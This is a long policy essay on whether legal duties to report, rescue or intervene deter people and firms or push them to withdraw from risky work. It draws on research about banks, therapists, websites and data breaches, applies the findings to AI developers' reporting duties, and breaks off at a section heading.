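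Suppose a man sees his neighbour beating a child and does nothing, perhaps because he isn't sure how serious it is. The next day he sees the child with a black eye and feels ashamed. He can phone the police at no legal risk unless the law required him to report the beating. If it did, he has already committed an offence, and phoning would mean confessing to it. If he keeps quiet, probably nobody will ever prove that he was a witness.

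Volokh accepts that the law will get some people to report at once, but he expects few, because someone who ignores the ordinary expectation of calling the police is unlikely to be swayed by the threat of a minor charge that is hard to prove. Suppose that, out of 100 witnesses, the law gets five more to report immediately, but ten who would have come forward later now stay silent. The law could still be worthwhile if the prompt calls stop a beating, but not if the late witnesses would have helped put a repeat offender in prison.

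There are several replies to this argument. Many witnesses don't know about the law, but a law they don't know about won't make them report promptly either. Witnesses might trust prosecutors to be lenient, but Volokh doubts that people with a guilty conscience would rely on that. A prosecutor could promise immunity, but only to a witness who has already been found, and the defence would use the promise to make the witness look unreliable. Immunity from prosecution also wouldn't stop the victim from suing the witness where the law allows it.

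Volokh's colleague Peter Arenella proposed a better solution, excusing anyone who eventually volunteers information or answers police questions. Volokh has little objection, but points out that it would turn a duty to report into something more like a duty to cooperate.

Volokh offers no data for his claim that the laws keep more witnesses silent than they persuade to act, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one. The courthouse survey suggests that both effects are small. If prosecutors almost never bring charges, a witness who knows this has little reason to come forward quickly or to fear coming forward late.

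He also makes an exception for doctors, who in many places must report gunshot wounds. He thinks this duty works because a doctor's silence can be discovered through medical records, nurses or the patient, so the doctor is much more likely to be caught than someone who sees a crime from a window. He makes another exception for accidents, where a late report is usually useless, so discouraging it does no harm.

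### A developer that has missed its deadline

The hospital case shows how this could affect a company. Suppose the engineer found the problem on 2 June, the law required the company to report it to the authorities within a week, and her manager decided to patch the model quietly instead. The patch only partly worked. In September, a new compliance manager reads the old messages and realises that the report was due about ninety days ago.

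Moran's bill, if it became law, would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. If the company reported now, it could face a penalty of up to $180 million. If it stayed silent for another ninety days and was then found out, it could face up to $360 million. Assuming the government always imposed the maximum, silence would be cheaper on average unless the company thought the chance of being found out was more than one half. The bill's protection for reports wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover penalties for reporting late.

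California's law has less of this problem. If the lateness counts as one violation, the company risks $1 million at most, and confessing in September costs it no more than confessing in July. A penalty that grows daily gives companies a much stronger reason to report on time, but also gives those that are already very late more to lose by speaking up. (Authorities can reduce the problem with leniency for those who report themselves.)

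In other ways a developer is more like Volokh's doctor than his bystander at the window. It is much more likely than a bystander to be found out, because it keeps logs and internal messages, and a dozen employees may know what happened, any of whom could leave and talk to a journalist. Its lawyers also know about the duty.

A late report about a dangerous AI system is also more useful than a late report about an ordinary accident. If the model is still helping people break into hospitals when the report arrives, the authority can still warn the hospitals. Discouraging late reports about AI would therefore do real damage, even if the law deterred them less often than it deters late reports from witnesses to a crime.

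Unlike the neighbour, a company can also send the report in September and claim that it only then understood what the engineer had found. New York's "reasonable belief" rule makes this harder, and giving a false date of discovery could be a crime. But a manager who described a vague early warning as inconclusive might well go unpunished.

The new compliance manager may be the person most likely to file a late report. She did nothing wrong in June, so she has no personal offence to confess. If the law punished individuals as well as the company, her predecessor would have a strong reason to hide the messages from her.

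### Staying away, or taking more risks

No study seems to have measured whether people avoid beaches, mountains or other risky places because they might have to rescue someone. Vermont would be a poor place to test this because the expected penalty is so small. Even if a hiker had a one-in-a-hundred chance of meeting someone in danger, always walked past, and was fined $100 one time in ten, the duty would cost him ten cents a trip, too little to change anyone's holiday plans. The French penalty is large enough to matter, but it applies nationwide, so there is no obvious comparison group of French hikers.

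Researchers have not directly studied the opposite effect either, in which people take more risks because others have to rescue them. The nearest evidence concerns naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. From the early 2000s, American states passed laws that made it easier for friends, relatives and other lay people to get and use it. These laws did not make rescue compulsory, but they could have the same effect, because a drug user who expects to be revived might take a larger or stronger dose.

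The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee tested this in a 2018 working paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*. Because states passed their laws at different times, the two could compare changes in opioid use in states that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere. They found that the laws led to more opioid-related emergency room visits and theft, and didn't reduce deaths overall. They estimated that deaths rose by 14% in the Midwest.

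Public health researchers objected strongly, mainly because states didn't pass these laws at random. Many passed them because deaths were already rising, and fentanyl, a far more dangerous opioid, was spreading through some regions at about the same time. Researchers comparing states could therefore mistake the effect of fentanyl for that of the law. Critics also pointed out that passing a law doesn't by itself supply people with naloxone, which was still scarce in many places.

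Other economists using similar methods reached different results. In 2017, Daniel Rees and colleagues used deaths from 1999 to 2014 to estimate that the laws reduced opioid-related deaths by 9 to 11%. They found no increase in the recreational use of painkillers. In 2019, Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Pacula and David Powell grouped the laws by how much they changed practice. Where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, fatal overdoses fell substantially over the following years, while weaker laws had little effect. Emergency visits for nonfatal overdoses also seemed to rise under the stronger laws.

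That rise could have happened without drug users becoming more reckless, because someone revived by a friend may go to hospital afterwards and may live to overdose again. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged this explanation, which is hard to separate from riskier behaviour in state-level figures. The later work makes it unlikely that extra risk-taking cancels out the lives saved, at least where the drug is actually available, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

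### Planned releases and unplanned rescues

These findings are of limited use for AI, partly because few people ever have to rescue anyone. Hyman's 1,266 documented rescues a year come to about one for every 240,000 Americans. Even if he missed 99 out of every 100, the average person would face one rescue in more than 2,000 years, and so would have little reason to plan around the duty. A company that releases a dozen systems a year to millions of people can expect to find something dangerous eventually, and it has lawyers whose job is to consider this before release. If duties to act discourage risky activity at all, they are more likely to do so among such companies than among hikers.

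The duties also require very different things. A bystander can usually meet a duty to rescue by phoning for help, and most of the statutes excuse bystanders if helping would be dangerous. The EU AI Act can require a developer to withdraw a product that earns most of its income, and losing the income is no excuse. Nearly all the rescue laws are easy to obey, so people would probably do little to avoid them even if expensive duties cause a lot of avoidance.

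Hyman's finding that people often rescue others without a legal duty doesn't carry over well to AI either. He thinks people may rescue by instinct, often before they have considered the risk. The directors of the leather-spray company had months to consider the risk, and they kept selling the product. A manager deciding whether to withdraw a model has a budget, colleagues who disagree, and no one in visible danger in front of her. She may still withdraw it, but a thousand rescues by brave swimmers are not much evidence that she will do so without a law.

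Volokh's argument applies better to AI, because it depends only on a deadline, a penalty for missing it, and someone who later regrets having kept quiet. In the bank case, the fines depended on a camera that the three customers didn't control, but an AI company usually owns the systems that would record the evidence and can decide how long to keep the recordings.

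## Whether banks, therapists and websites withdrew from risky work

A large bank handles suspicious payments every day, so it has far more reason than a hiker to plan around a duty to act. It can drop the customers who aren't worth the trouble. Therapists with violent patients and websites that carry strangers' advertisements can do the same. Since the 1970s, legislators and courts have subjected all three to duties or liabilities that depend on what they know about a danger, and researchers have tried to find out whether they withdrew from risky work. Companies that lost their customers' data, by contrast, mostly reported the losses and carried on.

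### Banks and their foreign customers

Banks in most countries must report transactions they suspect involve criminal money. In the United States, an employee who wilfully breaks the reporting rules can get up to five years in prison. Britain has the same maximum, and it applies even to staff who suspected nothing but had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Banks must also check who their customers are.

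The best measurements of withdrawal concern correspondent banking, in which a large international bank holds an account for a smaller foreign bank and makes payments for it. If a Croatian furniture maker sells chairs to a shop in Chicago, the shop's payment probably reaches Croatia this way. The large bank earns little from these accounts, and it may end up laundering money for the smaller bank's customers, whom it has never met.

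*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) describes how correspondent banking, which had always earned low profits, also became high-risk. In December 2012 HSBC was fined a then-record $1.9 billion for money laundering. In June 2014 the US authorities fined BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for litigation.

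*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) measured the decline with data from SWIFT, the messaging network that carries most cross-border payments. The number of active correspondent relationships fell 20% between 2011 and 2018. Latin America lost about 30% and North America about 12%. Relationships used for dollar payments fell faster than the rest, dropping 23% up to the end of 2017, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018).

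It's harder to say how much of this the money-laundering rules caused. In a survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, about 22% of banks said they had ended relationships for compliance or reputational reasons. About a third said some relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or other economic reasons, and about 40% cited a change of business strategy. These answers overlap, since a bank that leaves Moldova because payments there have become too expensive to check may describe this as a change of strategy.

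Borchert and colleagues asked the smaller banks that had lost the accounts why this had happened. Of the 91 that completed the survey, 37% said the main reason was that they brought in too little business to justify the cost of extra checks, and 32% blamed stricter enforcement. Only 3% cited lower demand from their own customers. However, these answers are the smaller banks' opinions about a decision other banks made.

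Rice and von Peter also found that countries that international monitors repeatedly listed as weak on money laundering lost 20 to 25 percentage points more of their relationships than other countries did. More corrupt countries also lost more, and countries with growing economies and trade lost fewer. But nearly every country lost some, including those with good controls. Low bank profits after the 2008 financial crisis gave banks a reason to cut back everywhere. Mergers between banks seem to explain little of the decline. Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary.

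The rules therefore probably explain much of where banks withdrew, but how much they contributed to the overall 20% is less certain. The data also can't separate the effect of the duty to report suspicious payments from that of the duty to check customers, or from that of sanctions law, which was the basis for the largest fine.

Meanwhile, the value of cross-border payments rose. The number of payment messages also rose, according to *New correspondent banking data*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Fewer banks were handling more payments, perhaps through longer chains of intermediaries. Some payments may have moved to cash or unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges, where nobody checks them, though the evidence is indirect.

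The withdrawal also hurt people who had nothing to do with crime. Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. When a local bank lost a correspondent bank, they compared firms in that town with similar firms in towns where no bank had lost one. Exports had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. Afterwards, firms in the affected towns became less likely to export, sold less abroad, replaced only part of the lost exports with sales at home, and eventually laid off workers.

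A developer could treat its customers in the same way. Suppose a small biology laboratory pays €2,000 a year for access to a model, and checking that the laboratory is legitimate costs €3,000. The developer would lose money by keeping the laboratory as a customer, even if its research were harmless.

### Therapists and the duty to warn

In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The therapist alerted the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar later killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police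 or taking other steps, so the rule combines a duty to report with a duty to intervene. Therapists who break it may have to pay damages but don't face prison.

Most other states adopted some version of the rule. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) explains that some states require therapists to act, others only allow them to break confidentiality, and a few give no guidance. Most states require the threat to be imminent, which commentators have taken to mean anywhere from a few days to several months away.

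Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate the duty's effect on homicide rates. An earlier version, in his 2011 dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, covers 1981 to 2003 and adjusts for unemployment, police spending, cocaine use and other factors. Edwards found that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%, or 0.4 a year for every 100,000 people. Laws that only allowed a warning had no clear effect.

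Edwards thinks the duty keeps dangerous people from getting treatment. A patient who knows his therapist may have to call the police keeps quiet about his violent thoughts or stops coming. A therapist who fears a lawsuit avoids the subject or turns dangerous patients away. In one survey from the 1970s, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. In a later survey, 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to get rid of the duty.

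Therapists who turn patients away are withdrawing from risky work, but patients' silence isn't evidence of that. Edwards didn't test which mattered more, and his data don't include how many patients therapists refused.

The 5% is also imprecise. When each law is counted from its first full year, the dissertation's estimate is 4.5%, but the data are compatible with anything from under 1% to about 8%. For laws that only allow a warning, the range is from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 11%. Edwards suggests that states should switch to such laws to reduce homicides, but these figures can't show that those laws are any safer.

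A 5% increase in homicides would be a surprisingly large effect. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, homicides by patients would have had to rise by half to produce that increase. The rise among patients could be smaller if the duty also kept many violent people from seeking therapy.

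One result in the dissertation doesn't fit the explanation. In four states, courts had only indicated that they would adopt the duty when a suitable case came up. Therapists there also had reason to be cautious, yet homicides by people other than strangers fell by about 16%. Such homicides rose by about 13% where legislators had imposed the duty. The fall may be due to chance, since it comes from only four states. How researchers classify such states also matters. Johnson and colleagues note that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while an earlier review counted 27.

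The timing of the laws is another problem, because more than half of the mandatory duties in Edwards's list date from 1985 to 1991, when crack cocaine was spreading unevenly across the country and bringing violence with it. He measured cocaine use by federal drug arrests and drug deaths, which are rough proxies. He tried to rule out a general rise in crime by checking whether the laws also seemed to affect car theft, larceny, robbery and manslaughter, and mostly they didn't. But one of the dissertation's two tables on manslaughter repeats the homicide figures almost digit for digit, apparently by mistake, and the estimate in the other is too imprecise to rule out a 5% rise.

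Econometricians have since shown that the kind of comparison Edwards made can mislead when places adopt a law in different years and its effect varies. For this reason, Borchert and colleagues used a newer method in their study of exporters.

Relying on the 5% figure would be rash, but people can plausibly respond to a reporting duty by avoiding whoever has to report them. If AI companies had to report users who ask how to break into hospital networks, some of those users would presumably move to a model that nobody monitors.

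### Websites that closed their personal ads

The US Congress passed FOSTA in March 2018, and it took effect on 11 April. The law made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years. It rises to 25 if the operator facilitates the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributes to sex trafficking (forced prostitution or the prostitution of children). The law also removed part of websites' immunity from lawsuits and state prosecutions over what their users post.

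FOSTA doesn't require websites to report or remove anything, but an operator that knowingly leaves up advertisements for prostitution has to worry that a prosecutor will treat this as evidence of intent. Within days of the vote in Congress, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its whole personals section, which most users visited only to look for a date. It said it couldn't put its other services at risk.

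*Sex Trafficking* (2021), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined where the trade in commercial sex went. GAO staff reviewed federal prosecutions from 2014 to 2020, examined 27 websites in November 2020 and interviewed officials. They found that many operators had moved their sites overseas and that buyers and sellers had spread out over many platforms, including social media, which made it harder for the police to gather tips and evidence. GAO didn't estimate whether prostitution or trafficking had risen or fallen.

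Much of the trade stayed online. In 2019, defendants in 84% of federal sex trafficking cases had mainly used the internet to find buyers, according to OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals*, though some of those cases may concern events before FOSTA. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law also pushed some sex workers who lost the websites into dangerous work on the street.

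Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex, five days before FOSTA took effect. OCCRP notes that the two events were too close together to attribute changes in the market to either one alone. Craigslist's decision is easier to attribute to FOSTA, because it came about two weeks before the seizure and the company blamed the law.

Prosecutors had brought only one case under the new offence by March 2021, partly because they already had older laws that worked. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, an official from the audit office said that three years might be too short to judge FOSTA's usefulness. Craigslist acted before it could see how often prosecutors would bring charges. The severe maximum sentence may have deterred it, but so may the prospect of lawsuits and state prosecutions, and nobody has separated their effects.

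### Companies that lose customers' data

By the end of 2009, 45 American states required companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. In at least 25 states, companies had to give notice if they reasonably believed that an unauthorised person had obtained the data. Others required notice only if harm was likely. The penalties were civil, with a maximum of $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida, although many states set no maximum. A company couldn't escape a state's law by moving, because the duty depended on where the customer lived.

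Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared complaints from victims of identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone's personal details to borrow or spend money, before and after states adopted data breach disclosure laws. The data covered 2002 to 2009. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that they found an average fall in identity theft of 6.1%.

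That result is somewhat fragile. A preprint by Romanosky and colleagues gives 5.7%, and their 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect, as quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. The number of complaints also depends on whether victims know about the theft and report it.

Surveys estimate that between 12% and 35% of identity theft begins with companies. If the 6.1% refers to all identity theft, the laws must have prevented between a sixth and a half of the thefts they could directly affect. That is possible, but the upper end seems implausible.

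Customers who receive a letter about a breach can cancel their cards or freeze their credit records, and companies may protect data better to avoid having to send such letters. Romanosky and colleagues couldn't determine which mattered more. They also couldn't measure the laws' effect by counting breaches, because the laws made companies disclose breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet about. The number of AI incidents that companies report will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

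Kesari argues in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that researchers have wrongly treated these laws as if they were all the same. But some require companies to notify regulators as well as customers, and some let victims sue. A single average effect for all the laws can hide which ones work.

Some critics had predicted that companies would innovate less with personal information or stop collecting it. Romanosky and colleagues didn't test this prediction, but companies went on collecting it. Reporting a breach was also less damaging than many had feared. In research that Romanosky and colleagues cite, the share prices of companies that disclosed a privacy breach fell by 0.6% on the day and soon recovered. Another study found that in the year after a security breach, companies' sales grew compared with those of similar companies. Companies still paid for lawyers, notification letters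 and free credit monitoring, but few could have saved much by giving up their customer records.

### Why some left and others stayed

Three conditions seem to encourage withdrawal: a small profit from the risky part of the business, a sanction far larger than that profit, and a vague standard. The table shows how they apply to the four fields and to two kinds of AI company.

| Who | Profit from the risky part | Possible sanction | How clear the standard is |
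| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank with accounts for foreign banks | small | fines in the billions, prison | vague: what counts as suspicious |
| Therapist with a violent patient | one patient's fees, easily replaced | damages for a death | vague: what counts as imminent or serious |
| General website with personal ads | little or none | prison, lawsuits | vague: what counts as facilitating |
| Company with customers' data | essential to the whole business | usually modest civil penalties | fairly clear: somebody took the data |
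| Frontier developer | large for its main model, small for some functions and customers | small in California, large in the EU | clearer for reporting than for intervening |
| Small deployer | often a modest saving | limited fines in the EU, prison in some Italian cases | vague for anyone without technical staff |

The conditions reinforce each other. Suppose a bank earns $50,000 a year from an account before paying for checks, and the checks cost $30,000. If a serious mistake could bring a $1 billion fine, a one-in-50,000 chance of that fine each year has an expected cost of $20,000, which cancels the remaining profit. With a clear standard, the bank could do the required checks and stop worrying, but with a vague one it can spend more and more on checks without knowing whether a court will think it has done enough, so closing the account is safer.

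Four fields are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because the data breach laws differ from the other three on every condition. The best evidence that profit matters comes from differences within a field. Craigslist made no money from its personal ads and closed them, while Backpage, which depended on revenue from sex ads, kept operating until the authorities seized it. Banks likewise kept more of their relationships in countries where trade was growing.

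On this evidence, duties to act are unlikely to make a frontier developer give up its main model, which is as essential to it as customer records are to a shop. California's penalties are tiny compared with the income from the model. The EU's are a much greater threat, but a company would rarely abandon its main product to avoid risking 3% of one year's income.

The developer is more likely to withdraw from a small part of its business. It might remove a function that helps a few hundred laboratories design proteins, or refuse customers who are expensive to check, as the banks did. This would reduce some dangers, but it could also take the model away from people who make others safer, such as a security researcher looking for weaknesses in a hospital's network before criminals find them.

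The banks could drop a few hundred small accounts, and Craigslist could close one section, while the rest of the business carried on. An AI developer could hardly respond the same way to a duty to withdraw its main model, because a danger can turn up in the functions that everyone uses. Such a duty has not been tested in any of the four fields.

A small deployer has less to lose by withdrawing. A private clinic with a turnover of €2 million a year might save €20,000 a year by using AI to decide which X-rays a doctor should read first. The EU AI Act limits fines for small companies to the lower of 3% of turnover and €15 million, so once the rules apply, the clinic would risk at most €60,000 for failing to suspend a dangerous system. That is only three years' savings, far less out of proportion than the banks' fines. But in Italy, a manager who deliberately leaves out human oversight and so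 endangers a patient's life could also go to prison.

The clinic must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, which is hard to judge without an engineer. If doctors can go back to reading the X-rays in order of arrival, suspending the system causes little disruption, and the clinic may as well use it until something seems wrong. If the clinic has cut its staff because the system saves time, suspending it could mean turning patients away. A cautious manager who foresees this might not buy the system, or might buy it and keep enough doctors to manage without it.

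## How duties change what companies look for and report

If a duty applies only when a company knows its product is dangerous, the company can avoid the duty by not finding out, and keep selling the product. Fear of punishment can also make a company send so many reports that nobody can find the serious ones.

### Why a company might not test

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) compare two rules for companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Mandatory disclosure requires a company that tests to publish the result, while voluntary disclosure lets it withhold a bad result.

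Suppose a drug costs nothing to make, and buyers would pay €10 for it if it were perfectly safe. There is an 80% chance that its side effects do €2 of harm to the average buyer, and a 20% chance that they do €14. The expected harm is €4.40, so buyers will pay €5.60 for it untested. If the company tests the drug and must publish the result, it can charge €8 after a good result and sells nothing after a bad one, which brings in €6.40 per buyer on average. The test is therefore worth 80 cents per buyer to the company.

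If the company may hide a bad result, it can go on charging €5.60, because buyers can't tell it from a company that never tested. Its average rises to €7.52 and the test is worth €1.92. So the duty to disclose more than halves what the company would spend on finding out. (In the full model, buyers become suspicious of silence and pay less for any drug without a published result. This makes testing still more valuable under voluntary disclosure, because a company that hasn't tested gets the lower price too.)

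Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the tests companies run, but voluntary disclosure leads companies to run more tests, which can reassure people who would otherwise avoid a safe product. This advantage matters less when an AI system endangers people who don't use it. A hospital that attackers break into gains nothing when a developer publishes a good test result. But mandatory disclosure still gives an AI developer the same reason to test less as it gives a drug company.

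In the earlier calculation, the developer noticed every danger. Suppose instead that it finds only the dangers it tests for, and that the duty to intervene covers only dangers it knows about. If it tests, it has to intervene when it finds a danger, and a release has an expected cost of €22 million. If it doesn't test, it pays only its share of the harm, and the expected cost is €10 million. It therefore skips any testing whose other benefits to it, minus the cost of the testing, are worth less than €12 million.

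For example, a round of tests might cost 5 and also reveal ordinary faults whose repair is worth 15 to the company. Without the duty, the company would run the tests and gain 10. With the duty, it skips them because skipping leaves it better off by 2, though society as a whole is worse off by 70.

The duty can do more harm than good if testing also finds dangers that are cheap to fix. Suppose half of all dangers need a patch that costs 20, the rest need a withdrawal that costs 200, and the test's other benefits just cover its cost. Without a duty, the company tests, patches the dangers it can fix cheaply because that saves it money, and ignores the others. Each release then costs society 61. With a duty, the company would have to withdraw some products if it tested, so it stops testing. It then misses the dangers it would have patched, and the cost to society rises to 100 per release.

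Not testing saves a company less if it would learn of the dangers anyway. If users or journalists would report 70% of them to the company, skipping the tests saves it only 3.6 instead of 12. The incentive not to test is strongest for dangers that stay hidden for a long time, such as a jailbreak that only a few attackers know.

A duty to report discourages testing much less than a duty to intervene does. In the earlier example, reporting raised the expected cost of a release from 10 to 11, so the company would skip only tests worth less than 1 to it. But if the authority ordered a withdrawal after every report, reporting would cost the company about as much as intervening.

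### Searching for child abuse images

The United States already has a reporting duty that depends on knowledge. Online services must report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, the duty begins when a service has "actual knowledge" of the facts. The U.S. Code (2022) says services don't have to monitor their users.

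Congress had a constitutional reason for leaving searches voluntary. If the law forced companies to search users' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police, who usually need a warrant.

A service that knowingly and wilfully failed to report used to risk a fine of up to $150,000 for a first offence. The REPORT Act, a 2024 U.S. law, raised this to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. Repeat offenders can now be fined up to $1 million.

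If Polinsky and Shavell are right, companies should have little interest in looking, and most don't seem to find much. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 2,000 registered companies, of which just over 300 reported anything that year. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the reports. Some of the companies that reported nothing may have had nothing to find.

The biggest companies do search for abusive material, though. Meta sent nearly 11 million of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) says that it searches for such material even though the law doesn't require it to. Concern about its reputation and the attention of politicians is a likelier motive than fear of a $1 million fine, which is small for a company of Meta's size and wouldn't apply to a failure to search anyway. Searching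 for known images is also fairly cheap, because NCMEC gives companies a list of more than 12 million digital fingerprints to check uploads against.

Companies can also stop a voluntary search. In December 2020, a change in European privacy law removed the legal basis for scanning messages. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) records that reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% and stayed low until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. The American duty to report did not change, so more than half of those reports seem to have depended on scanning that no law required. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, and its July replacement excludes some encrypted messages.

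End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, has a similar effect. Facebook began to introduce it in December 2023. CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but Souras, testifying for NCMEC, explains that Meta had started to bundle reports about the same viral image. Without bundling, incidents fell from 36.2 million to 29.2 million, the NZ Herald reports, and NCMEC called Facebook's encryption the "likeliest factor". Meta accounted for 6.9 million of the 7 million drop, according to IBTimes UK, which also describes unsealed court filings in which Meta staff estimated the effect beforehand. According to one document, encryption would have left the company unable to give the police data in 600 child exploitation cases.

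None of this shows that the duty to report caused the encryption, since encryption also protects users from hackers and governments, and the fines are trivial for Meta. But a company can lawfully make itself unable to see a danger, and then a duty that depends on knowledge no longer applies. An AI developer can do this by offering private conversations that it doesn't store. A developer that publishes its model's weights sees none of the conversations other people have with their copies.

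### Findings that nobody writes down

Companies may also investigate an incident but keep the results quiet. In a 2023 study, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others about what happens after a cyberattack. They found that lawyers often run the investigation so that its results count as confidential legal advice. The lawyers limit who can see the findings, and sometimes tell the investigators not to write a final report, because customers who sue might obtain it. The company's security staff may therefore never learn exactly what went wrong.

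These accounts come from people in the business, so they don't show how many findings disappear in this way. They suggest that a duty to report an incident may produce a report with little in it. A company can fill in California's form without explaining why the model failed.

Moran's bill would keep a developer's report to the government from being used in court, but presumably wouldn't protect the company's internal analysis. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the report short and advise the engineers not to write a long internal analysis.

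*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, suggests that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A company that kept its findings secret would then lose the payout. Trout and colleagues also recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, and a voluntary, anonymised database for other incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

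### When a company counts as knowing

AI laws differ in what a company must know before its duties begin. California's law, in Counsel Stack's text, refers to "discovering" an incident, while New York's, in the New York State Senate's text, also counts facts that support a reasonable belief.

The table compares these triggers with a third, liability for what a company should have known. It covers only incidents serious enough for the law to apply.

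| What happens in the company | California: discovery | New York: facts that support a reasonable belief | What the company should have known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer finds the incident and her manager agrees | duty begins | duty begins | duty begins |
| The engineer has strong evidence, but her manager calls it inconclusive | open to dispute | duty begins | duty begins |
| Software flags the conversations, but nobody reads them | probably no duty | probably no duty | duty begins if a careful company would have read them |
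| The company doesn't monitor conversations at all | no duty | no duty | duty begins if a careful company would have monitored them |

New York's duty still applies only once somebody learns the facts, so it does little about a company that doesn't look for them. Even a rule that treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, like the one in the Model Penal Code, usually requires proof that the company already suspected something specific.

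New York also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. On its own, this requirement has the same weakness, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The frameworks that large developers must publish should commit them to making such assessments.

Both states also let members of the public report incidents. This makes it riskier for a developer to avoid learning about incidents, because an authority that hears of one from, say, a hospital can ask the developer what it knows.

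California's law and Moran's bill both exempt some behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it. This protects the incentive to test, since a developer can try to make its model deceive people without having to report every success. But the authority may then hear about a dangerous tendency only after it appears in ordinary use.

### Making companies look

Lawmakers could require companies to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much companies find out, but they doubt that it can. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but don't require them to test for a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a certain flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to find out whether the smoke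 is poisonous.

A list of AI tests would have the same gaps and would go out of date sooner. The engineer's discovery depended on a way of asking that no official list would have contained beforehand. A developer that passed every required test could still avoid looking further. But a required test catches dangers that everyone already knows about, and a company can't save money by staying ignorant of those. The constitutional difficulty with searching for abuse images doesn't arise when a company tests its own model before release, though it might if a law required companies to read users' conversations.

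Outside auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they are less able to find out what else the company knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor couldn't certify that a company lacks information, because the auditor can't tell whether the company is hiding it. An auditor whom the company pays also has a reason not to ask too many questions. Governments can demand documents and question people under oath, with criminal penalties for lying.

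Outsiders the company doesn't pay may be more useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for independent evaluators, so that researchers who test a model in good faith needn't fear legal action from its developer. When such a researcher tells the company about a danger, the company knows about it, whether it wanted to or not, so its duty to act begins even under California's wording. This helps only with models that outsiders can use, not those a company keeps for itself.

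Liability for what a company should have known deals with ignorance more directly. Suppose the company in the example faces an expected sanction of 150 whenever a system it didn't test turns out to be dangerous. Not testing then costs it 25 per release, while testing and intervening costs 22, so the company will pay for a test with a net cost of up to 3. But testing reduces society's loss from 100 to 40, so a test would be worth up to 60 to society. The sanction would have to be 720 to make the company pay for a test that expensive, so a penalty large enough to make a company act on dangers it knows about may be far too small to make it test for them.

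Strict liability would do better in theory. If the company pays for all the harm, not testing costs it 100 and testing costs it 40, so it values the test at 60. Polinsky and Shavell reach a related result for consumer products. Under strict liability, a duty to disclose risks makes no difference to buyers, because they are compensated either way, and the company still has its own reason to learn about the risks. Under ordinary negligence liability, a company that manufactures its product carefully expects to pay nothing, so it gains as much from silence as it would with no liability. The advantage of strict liability depends on victims being able to prove their losses and companies being able to pay, which is doubtful for the largest AI risks.

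Courts also make mistakes about what a company should have known. After a disaster, the flagged conversation that mattered looks obvious, even if it was one of 40,000. A company that fears being judged in hindsight can protect itself by reporting all 40,000.

### How reports lose their value

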